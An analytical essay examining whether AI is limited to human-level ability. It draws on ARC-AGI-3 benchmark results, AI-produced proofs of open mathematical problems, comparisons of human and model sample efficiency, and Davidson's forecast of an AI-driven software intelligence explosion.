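On one reading of these results, AI can now learn unfamiliar rules about as efficiently as people can. The games were private and designed to differ from the public ones and from existing video games. Apart from some easy opening levels, the foundation rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 attempts, so Astra couldn't have succeeded by trying moves at random. Astra also wrote notes describing rules and plans, as one would expect from a player that understands the game.

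The number of actions combines the moves spent learning a game with the moves spent winning it, so a lower total does not necessarily mean faster learning. Suppose a person takes 15 actions to work out the rules of a level and 25 to complete it, while Astra takes 16 and 4. Astra needs half as many actions in total because it plans much better, even though it learns slightly more slowly. Researchers could separate the two by counting the actions a player takes before it first correctly predicts the effect of each control.

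The other reading is that Astra did well because its training had included many similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with versions 1 and 2, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check and train on those. Repeating this millions of times would cover the possible puzzles so densely that the model would have little left to work out during the test.

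The best evidence for this comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it version 2 puzzles as tables of whole numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC-AGI puzzles. It had evidently seen the format many times, so keeping the test puzzles private doesn't keep the format unfamiliar. This doesn't prove that Google set out to train for the test, since people have discussed the puzzles online for years. Knowing the colours also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

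ARC Prize's report on Astra mentions no comparable sign for version 3. OpenAI states that its two changed settings "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but this is about the harness, not Astra's training data. A list of the games in that data would do a lot to resolve the question.

The competition results show that systems prepared for a particular kind of game can do well on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computing power. If Faisal has the figures right, one of them scored 72.56% on private games, which its makers had never seen. That is higher than Astra's score with the Standard harness, but the test conditions differ, so the scores don't show which system is better. Still, a high score on the private games doesn't require a general-purpose model, and it may reflect knowledge the makers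 built in.

However, preparing a system for particular games does not seem to be enough. The foundation had earlier tested a harness that researchers at Duke University designed with a few public games in mind. Using that harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Astra averaged 99.9% over 55 private games, so whatever it learned in training must have been general enough to cover nearly all of them.

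If Astra learned the games as it played, the second premise of the ceiling argument is false even for unfamiliar rules. If it had instead practised on millions of generated games, a weaker form of the premise holds, because the model still needed relevant experience. But that experience would not have come from the finite stock of human text, and developers could keep generating more. The limit would then be that each new kind of problem needs its own preparation, as careful sceptics argue.

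### Computation and insight

Another objection is that Astra makes up for a lack of insight with a huge amount of computation. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra was therefore roughly 20 to 27 times as expensive as a person, and its score doesn't reflect this cost.

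Turning down Astra's reasoning effort barely lowered its score with the adapter. This is some evidence against the objection, but it isn't decisive, because Astra could still write notes before each move, and the run with no reasoning effort cost more than the run that scored 99.9%. The expense is a good reason to deny that Astra learns as cheaply as a person, but a weaker reason to deny that it learns at all, particularly since the price of a given level of AI performance tends to fall.

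Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. For version 3, that explanation is hard to reconcile with the foundation's policy of using the same system prompt for every model. The researchers would have to be referring to the adapter, which changes what the model remembers, but Astra's score without the adapter was still the highest any model had achieved under those conditions.

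### What Chollet expected and concluded

In a February 2026 post, quoted by a commenter on Hacker News, Chollet expected version 3 to be saturated in "about one year". A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate the best systems. He added that the numbers would "go up fast" if the big laboratories targeted the test. With OpenAI's settings, saturation took about seven months from that post. With the Standard harness, models were still far from saturation in September, but the year he had forecast was not over.

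He told Fast Company that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. But he also told Fast Company that he expected companies to do to version 3 what they had done to version 2, though with more difficulty and at greater expense, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. The passage describes their tactic as "preemptive brute forcing", an attempt to guess every possible task in advance. If companies can raise scores quickly that way, a rapid rise alone can't show whether they have made real progress towards AGI.

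In a report on Astra that Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the model a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that it is AGI. The Next Web quotes Chollet's co-founder Mike Knoop as saying "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

That is a change from April, when the foundation presented version 3 as a test that people could pass and AI could not. But the foundation had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it gives a good reason. Every game has fixed rules, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and there is a definite way to win. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody has designed the problem to have a solution.

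## Evidence from open research problems

If a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before, it has produced something that the stock of human text did not contain, so the second premise of the ceiling argument, taken literally, is false. But the text may still have contained every method the solution needed. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a published solution. Further along, it combines known techniques in ways that can amount to real research.

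An open problem isn't always hard. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and some stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, says AI solved many of these with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao listed other weaknesses of announcements of single results: companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose the cost or how much people guided the model.

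### Two of 68 problems under a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark avoids most of these weaknesses. Bloom picked the problems he thought most interesting and difficult from 652 open Erdős problems, which gave 68 conjectures. He included only conjectures whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each conjecture is written in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof, and the model has to prove or disprove it. Every model got one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget, a 72-hour limit and no internet access, though it could search 476,000 mathematics papers.

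GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 unsolved problems (3%). Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. The same month, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of 43 very hard problems with known answers, and Epoch declared that test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra did far worse on the unsolved problems, but that doesn't indicate a ceiling at human level, since people had failed on all 68.

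Further attempts, some with bigger budgets, brought Astra's total to five solved conjectures. It disproved one in all six attempts at it and proved another in all four. All 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures failed, so the average success rate on those 56 was probably below 2%. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean.

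The oldest of the five problems concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second has a smaller largest number. Erdős asked how small the largest of n such numbers can be. With powers of two it is half of 2^n, and the best earlier construction reduced it to 0.22 of 2^n. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that it could never fall below some fixed positive fraction of 2^n, which Astra disproved. While trying to understand the proof, Bloom found a more natural way to express it, in terms of lattices.

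### Claims and checks from September to November 2026

The most famous results came from the companies, whose budgets and failures outsiders can't compare. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations for fluids can break down, for example by predicting an infinite speed. In October it published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and checked that they were internally consistent.

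On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no written proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude's own account runs to about 60,000 pages. The next day, the Mathlib Initiative, which works on Lean's mathematical library, and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

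According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in mathematics that Alpöge had not yet mastered.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture of Leslie Valiant's, from 1979, concerns two similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof implies that for an n × n table, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

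n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

for some constant c, and OpenAI's proof gives the same formula with 1/4 in place of 1/3. A polynomial has a fixed exponent, and this exponent keeps growing, so the cost eventually exceeds every polynomial.

The next day OpenAI claimed to have found exactly how the number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers, grows with their size. The school method takes about n³ operations for two n × n matrices, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. OpenAI's paper gives 2.25 as the lowest possible exponent, which would rule out the hoped-for exponent of 2.

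A proof that passes Lean can still prove something slightly different from the intended statement, as the matrix result shows. The Russian-language report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножития матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean version of that result covers only calculations without division, while the paper also allows division. For the Riemann hypothesis, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one. This report is hard to reconcile with the joint declaration by the two Lean organisations, which endorsed the work as a proof of the hypothesis itself.

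| Result | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI | Mathematicians say it appears correct | Full vetting |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many | Checks of the rest, and human study of most |
| Riemann hypothesis | Several proof checkers, and two Lean organisations | Journal review, and a proof people can read |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean proofs from both companies; three separate checkers passed Anthropic's | A documented full review by mathematicians |
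| Matrix multiplication | A Lean proof of a narrower statement | The full statement, and independent review |

The first row follows AFP's account in Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* is the source for the three checkers for VP ≠ VNP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that when Anthropic published that proof, it said "No human mathematician has checked" it.

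Specialists mostly expect the proofs to hold. James Maynard of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% confident in the Riemann proof. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he now presumes any proof published directly by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. That presumption seems reasonable for the parts that Lean covers and somewhat generous for the rest. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million each for the Riemann and Navier–Stokes problems, requires journal publication and two years of scrutiny.

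De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that these results are not proofs, because a proof must give people understanding and millions of lines of code do not. Even if they are right, a system that can settle a question people couldn't settle has outperformed people on that question. But their objection matters for judging originality, because nobody can tell whether a proof contains a new idea until someone understands it.

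### The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture

Mathematicians understand one of the major results well. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. His best arrangement was a square grid. A point 8 across and 1 up from another is √65 away, and so is a point 7 across and 4 up, because 8² + 1² = 7² + 4² = 65. A point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance, counting every direction. Shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives nearly eight unit pairs per point. In larger grids, points can have even more neighbours at a single distance, so the number of unit pairs grows slightly faster than n.

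Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. If the number of pairs is n^(1+ε), he expected ε to shrink towards zero as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements for which ε doesn't shrink towards zero. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof. They calculate that ε is about 6 × 10^−38, which is too small to notice in any drawing but stays the same however many points there are.

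In their simplified version, the argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Treat points as numbers. The point a across and b up becomes the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this system 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Choosing one factor of 5 and one of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i or (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, and both have length √65. Each further prime of this kind doubles the choices.
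2. Find the bottleneck. The grid gets more choices only by using more primes, and they get larger. The grid must then grow quickly too, which is why ε shrinks.
3. Change the number system. Mathematicians can enlarge the ordinary numbers into systems called number fields, whose size they measure by a number called the degree. In suitable fields, a single prime such as 101 splits into more and more pairs of factors as the degree rises, so the choices multiply without any larger primes.
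4. Control the losses. Factorisation is less tidy in large fields, and their whole-number elements can be more thinly spread. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an endless sequence of fields in which these losses grow only at a fixed exponential rate. By using high enough powers of 101, the choices can grow faster.
5. Return to the plane. The elements of a large field form a regular lattice in many dimensions. The proof takes a bounded piece of this lattice and projects it onto the plane in a way that keeps the chosen differences exactly one unit long.

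Most of these ideas were already in the literature. Erdős's grid is the simplest case of the construction. Researchers had used such sequences of fields to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings, and Ellenberg and Venkatesh had published an argument similar to the one that finds the numbers of length one. The new parts were letting the degree of the field grow without limit in this problem and the two lemmas that make this work. OpenAI's model used many primes and a harder argument, and Will Sawin reduced this to one prime after reading its proof.

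Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. He thinks people missed it because finding it required spending a long time on the problem, seriously trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, persisting with number fields, and knowing the relevant theory well. The model met all four conditions. Bloom credits it with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

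Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, would not have hesitated to recommend the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. But he was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine it finding a counterexample by trying many things, but he thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a second system, a group of agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, later arrived at the central structure of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration without internet access. This suggests that any person or AI system that knew the literature and kept trying could have found the idea. The result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's because the researchers already knew the conjecture was false, and even asking the agents for a counterexample would have given them an important hint.

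### Fields without a quick check

Outside mathematics, it is harder to establish what a model contributed. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, the discovery is not a clean test of what Claude can find on its own, because the group had given it some of the relevant findings.

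Laboratory tests can confirm a claim about what an enzyme does, but not who had the idea. Establishing that would require a chronological comparison of what the group told Claude and what Claude concluded. Mathematics has a milder form of the same problem. Alpöge was at the centre of a dispute over credit for work on fluid equations, in which OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

AI research falls between mathematics and biology. Software can check whether an experiment runs, but no existing program can check whether it answers the research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

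The split between good engineering and rejected research would be expected if models improve fastest on tasks where a program can score their attempts. But two case studies can't establish this, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way. A better test would use reviewers who didn't know which paper came from an AI system.

The First Proof project did something like this for mathematics, using ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Thirty experts refereed the written solutions for correctness, novelty and exposition without knowing who produced them. The best system scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) in *Nature*. That score is already out of date, but this approach could extend to fields with no proof checker. The method is slow because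 experts have to grade each new system's solutions from scratch.

Choosing what to work on is even harder to test. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the right intermediate statements is often much harder for him than proving them.

### Recombination and new concepts

Many mathematicians think that AI has so far combined existing ideas on a huge scale without inventing concepts. The unit-distance proof fits that description well, as does OpenAI's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things "that people had toyed with" but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity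 to put together. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI has also said Astra "isn’t building new branches of mathematics".

The usual reply is that most human discovery is recombination too. Adamczewski and Bloom observe that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a small change to a known method could solve even a famous problem. Gowers suspects that the unit-distance disproof was less original than Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem. But he attributes the originality of their solution to surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem, and finding unexpected connections is also a kind of recombination.

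Finite training data need not limit AI to human-level performance, because known techniques can be combined in new ways. If mathematics had only 1,000 techniques and a proof used four of them, there would be about 41 billion combinations, and people have tried only a tiny fraction of those. A system that only recombined known techniques could surpass every living mathematician and keep making progress for a long time. But recombination might never produce a new concept, as negative numbers once were.

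A problem's difficulty alone doesn't show which of the two its proof required. In March 2026, Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Such expectations can be wrong. Mathematicians had developed a research programme, Geometric Complexity Theory, to attack a question closely related to VP ≠ VNP, but Aaronson notes that neither company's proof uses it. From the little he understood at first, both proofs compress the calculation in some elaborate way and finish with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

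The Riemann proof may be different. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the October result. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of it is deep theory-building and how much relies on existing techniques. There are also signs of new methods in simpler problems. Physics World describes an Erdős problem that people had tried to solve with probability theory for 60 years before a language model found another approach, which led to a proof of less than a page. That approach was new, although new approaches can still use familiar concepts.

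Gowers suggests a way to measure this, based on the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. For the unit-distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. If the hints take k bits to encode and the expert then needs time t to reconstruct the proof, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try every possible series of k bits.

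This formula shows how far scale can replace insight. A system that can explore a million possibilities can do without about 20 bits of hints, and one with a thousand times as much computing power can do without about 30. A proof that needs 100 bits of hints corresponds to about 10^30 possibilities, so a system that finds it must be good at judging which directions are promising. Gowers's hunch is that the hints needed for the unit-distance result were fairly short and that those for Guth and Katz's result would be quite a bit longer. He doesn't expect AI to remain limited to results that need only short hints.

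Researchers could test whether AI succeeds mainly through patience and breadth by writing hints for several AI proofs and several recent human ones, then giving the hints to experts who had seen neither set of proofs. If the experts consistently needed far fewer hints for the AI proofs than for human proofs of similarly famous problems, that would support this explanation. If they needed as many or more, the explanation would fail. The test would not directly detect a new concept, because a long series of hints can consist entirely of known ideas in an unlikely order.

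A definition would be better evidence of a new concept if it was absent from earlier work, made a proof much shorter, and then helped solve problems it was not designed for. Usefulness on other problems isn't enough to show that an idea is new. The unit-distance technique was largely a combination of known parts, but The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that people adapted it within a week to disprove another major conjecture. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, and infers that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. That framework would be stronger evidence than any single theorem if specialists find that it is new.

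They would also have to establish where the concept came from. People who work through a machine's proof often add better ideas than it contained, as Bloom did with lattices and Sawin with his single prime. The original Lean files can help because they record which definitions the model introduced. If mathematicians eventually shorten the Riemann proof to a readable length using only definitions from before 2026, then recombination was enough to solve the best-known problem in mathematics. The claim that AI only recombines will be very hard to defend if every short version depends on an object that first appears in Claude's code.

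## Learning a new field from little data, and what it means for forecasts

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its literature is large and software can check proofs. Most fields lack at least one of these advantages, so how soon AI masters them depends partly on its sample efficiency, meaning how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. People seem far more sample-efficient than machines, and several forecasts of AI progress depend on whether that gap will close.

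### How much people and models read

An English-speaking child hears and reads roughly 100 million words by about the age of 12. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on "human-sized" amounts of text, uses this figure as its upper limit. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), BabyLM's 100-million-word collection is meant to mimic everything such a child takes in by that age. The imitation is rough, because only about 28 million of the words come from recorded speech to children, and much of the rest from film subtitles, stories and a simplified Wikipedia. But the total looks about right, since Dwarkesh Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, which over 16 waking hours a day gives about 210 million words by the age of 18.

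Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 270,000 times as much text as the child's hundred million words (about 130 million tokens). At 2,000 words an hour, a person would need over two million years to get through Qwen3's training text.

This ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because Qwen3 also knows far more than a 12-year-old. A fair comparison would measure how much text each needs to reach the same level of skill. BabyLM comes closer by training models on roughly as many words as a child encounters and testing what they learn. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is hard to get models as small as BabyLM's to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, which large models do readily. The BabyLM models are both small and trained on little text, so this result doesn't show which causes the difficulty.

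### Whether the comparison is fair

Many people object that evolution trained humans long before they were born. Patel replies that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, so the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He thinks evolution instead supplied a good learning method, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime.

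A little of the right knowledge can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. The fact that objects still exist when out of sight can be stated in one short sentence, but a learner that didn't know it would have to work it out from many scenes. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise ladders, enemies or safe ground. The time people took to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. The players had been learning since childhood, so the experiment can't show how much of their knowledge was inborn.

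Patel's other reply is stronger. If the trillions of tokens only make up for what evolution gave humans, a model that has already trained on them should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. But AI companies pay large numbers of experts to demonstrate each new skill, including specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files.

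People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which a word count leaves out. If the senses deliver a billion bits a second, a person takes in over 300 times as many bits in 18 years of waking life as Qwen3's text contains. Nearly all of those bits are repetition, though, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, which would still leave Qwen3 with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much.

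He also points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument about fluid intelligence. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential. But a blind person still hears and touches, so it doesn't show that people could do without sensory data. BabyLM let competitors add pictures to the text, and none of these entries beat the organisers' baseline models. That is weak evidence too, because there were few entries and captioned pictures are very unlike what a child sees.

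Children can also choose what to learn about, which in theory can enormously reduce the data they need. A learner that chooses each test temperature can find a metal's melting point to within a millionth of the possible range in 20 tests, by halving the remaining range each time. With random temperatures, it would need about a million tests. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* acknowledges that choosing what to learn could account for the entire gap, but finds what children actually choose to explore unimpressive as training data.

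The brain's greater size explains only part of why people need less data than AI models. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, against perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a leading model, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much size could help. When a developer divides computing power optimally between parameters and text, the loss from limited model size is about 0.82 times the loss from limited data. An infinitely large model would remove the loss from limited size, so the loss from limited data could grow by a factor of 1.82 without making predictions worse. Because that loss falls only slowly as text increases, the model would need about 8.5 times less text, which Patel rounds to 10. The gap he is trying to explain is a factor of thousands to millions, so he concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

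### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can learn from its prompt without any change to its parameters. Sixteen worked examples, for instance, more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy at base-9 addition. On this evidence, pre-training is a little like a person's childhood and education, which take a long time but make later learning quick. The amount of data a model needs for its next skill matters more for forecasts than the amount it needed for all its earlier skills combined.

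But those 16 examples taught GPT-4 a variation on something it already knew, and learning a whole field is much harder. An engineer who spends five years at a factory gradually comes to understand its machines. A model that learns only within a prompt can use only what fits in the prompt, and its parameters don't change over those five years. Forethought considers this kind of learning less flexible than human learning and unable to work over similarly long periods.

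Inefficient learning is also affordable for common tasks because, as Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. If teaching a model a routine accounting task costs $10 million, the training costs one cent per use over a billion uses, but $100,000 per use over a hundred. Poor sample efficiency therefore matters most for work that is rare, specific to one workplace or constantly changing.

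### Forethought's forecast

Research is that kind of work, because its problems keep changing. Some forecasters nevertheless expect AI to take over AI research and then improve itself very quickly. Transformer describes the idea that this could produce what Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in under a year. Davidson asks how much a shortage of data would slow this down in Forethought's September 2026 analysis.

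He divides the future into three periods. In the first, developers keep scaling up AI until it matches human researchers. In the second, which he calls a software intelligence explosion, AI rapidly improves its own software inside a data centre while the supply of chips grows slowly. In the third, AI learns the jobs in the rest of the economy.

Davidson doesn't expect the quantity of data to hold back the explosion. Better software achieves the same ability with less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. He thinks data quality and coverage will cause more trouble.

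#### Above the human-quality ceiling

To improve beyond the best data that people can supply, an AI system has to think for a long time to construct better demonstrations. This uses computing power that the company also needs for experiments. Davidson expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because experts can still set problems that they can't solve but whose answers they can check.

He also argues that progress can still accelerate. Suppose that, without a data shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If constructing data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second about six weeks. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

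This conclusion assumes that each step is delayed by about the same proportion. Davidson expects this because neither step can draw on better human data. But checking may also get harder as the work becomes more advanced. If the first step took 50% longer and the second took six times as long, each would take six months, and progress would not accelerate. His argument is therefore most convincing for work like formal proofs, where a program can check an answer however advanced it is.

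The ceiling may also matter less than he suggests. As he points out, training data in many areas has been approaching it for years, and if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

#### Techniques that nobody has explained

Davidson also worries about what he calls the "paradigm tax". Current models are built on the Transformer, a network design published in 2017. Models work well with this design because they have trained on the original paper and on millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to questions and pieces of code about it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet, so an AI system that had caught up with human researchers could fall behind them again as a result of its own discovery.

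The AI could write a paper about its invention and add it to the next model's training data, but an inefficient learner wouldn't get much from a few papers. It would need many examples of the new technique used in different settings. AI could generate these, but that would take time and computing power. Alternatively, if researchers could make the learner efficient enough to learn from as little data as people do, the problem would largely disappear.

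In the Manufactoria experiment, a model mastered a newly invented programming notation without millions of human explanations, but it needed hundreds of training puzzles, an exact way to check its solutions, and carefully designed rewards. A model learning a new way to choose research questions would have none of these.

Human researchers also have to learn new techniques, and nobody has much experience with a technique when it first appears. Davidson expects AI eventually to be much better than people at learning new techniques, because thousands of copies can practise at once and learn from the results.

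#### At most twice as long

Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. This is his judgement rather than a calculation, and it covers only the explosion itself. He thinks data shortages might significantly delay the earlier period, in which AI catches up with human researchers, and therefore the start of any explosion, especially if reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly.

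A reader commenting on the Forethought essay suggests that the explosion may not be able to start until AI is about as sample-efficient as people. Choosing good experiments requires keeping up with a changing field, and each new development supplies only a few examples to learn from. Davidson answers a similar objection by saying that people would keep doing the parts of research that have little data. Without their help, AI would have to compensate with constant checking and very long reasoning. This might work, but it makes the factor of two less reassuring, because research may be slowest just when he needs it to speed up.

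For the third period, Davidson proposes that 1,000 people in each job wear cameras and record their screens. In four months, each group would produce over 300 years of experience, enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person to learn the job. He guesses that AI would then learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

Companies may refuse to share their data, however, because it gives them an advantage over competitors. In Davidson's example, three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise to $9, or $3 each. But if only two sold, profits would be $5, and the third company could take $4 of that because nobody could do without it. Each company would therefore earn more by holding out if the others sold. Davidson still expects most to agree to share their data in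 the end, partly because a contract could restrict the resulting AI to the company that supplied the data.

### Whether learning algorithms transfer

Davidson's forecast for the wider economy relies on his claim that learning algorithms transfer between fields even when trained networks don't. Besides AlphaZero, he cites the Transformer design, which was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. He also cites the human brain, which evolved among hunter-gatherers, yet people use it to do string theory.

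These examples support the claim, but only the human example clearly supports the forecast. AlphaZero's algorithm transferred to new games and the Transformer to new fields, but both need large amounts of data each time. In robotics, according to Dwarkesh Patel, developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots still can't do complex, open-ended work. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. An algorithm that works in every field is little help at a factory if it needs a million examples and the factory can supply only a hundred.

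The brain is general and efficient, which proves that such a learner is possible. But it evolved to deal with the physical world and other people, and only later turned out to be good at mathematics and programming. Davidson's argument depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from tasks inside a computer to work outside it. An algorithm could learn programming efficiently by relying on features of code, such as exact repeatability, that don't exist in a workshop, where conditions vary.

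He replies that AI companies can test for this, which evolution couldn't. They could develop a learning method on programming and mathematics, then see how quickly it learns accounting software, an online game and an old government computer system. They would keep only the methods that did well on all of them and try those on a few physical tasks. The plan is sensible because it would detect a method that worked only for programming. But unless the physical trials were varied enough, it would miss an assumption that held for every digital task and failed on physical ones.

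Learning within a prompt also blurs the distinction between a learning algorithm and a trained network, because the network acquired the learning algorithm in training. Davidson calls this an in-between case, since a trained network still has to transfer to the new field. He thinks learning within a prompt is one of the more promising routes to human-level efficiency, along with better training methods, synthetic data and entirely new designs. He hopes that future networks will store mostly a general way of learning instead of expertise in particular skills, and he thinks this may require a change as large as the invention of the Transformer.

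### If every field needs its own data

A more pessimistic scenario assumes that nobody builds such a learner soon. Developers are running out of new human text, models don't generalise very well, and good data is easy to produce only in some fields. AI then advances wherever developers can simulate the work or score it automatically, and lags elsewhere. It remains much better at using stored knowledge than at solving unfamiliar problems.

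AI would continue to improve quickly at programming, mathematics and digital games. It would also continue to improve quickly at business tasks that companies can record in large numbers, and in sciences that already have a lot of data, such as the study of protein structure. Progress in robotics could be fast or slow, because ordinary mechanics is fairly easy to simulate but people's homes vary widely. Progress in medicine would be slow, because the body is too complicated to simulate well and experiments on it take time.

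The most important uncertainty is how good AI will be at AI research. AI could become an excellent programmer and still be mediocre at choosing experiments. Researchers would then have very good assistants but would still have to wait for slow, expensive experiments, and a tenfold speed-up might take years to achieve. The rapid acceleration Davidson describes would start late or not at all.

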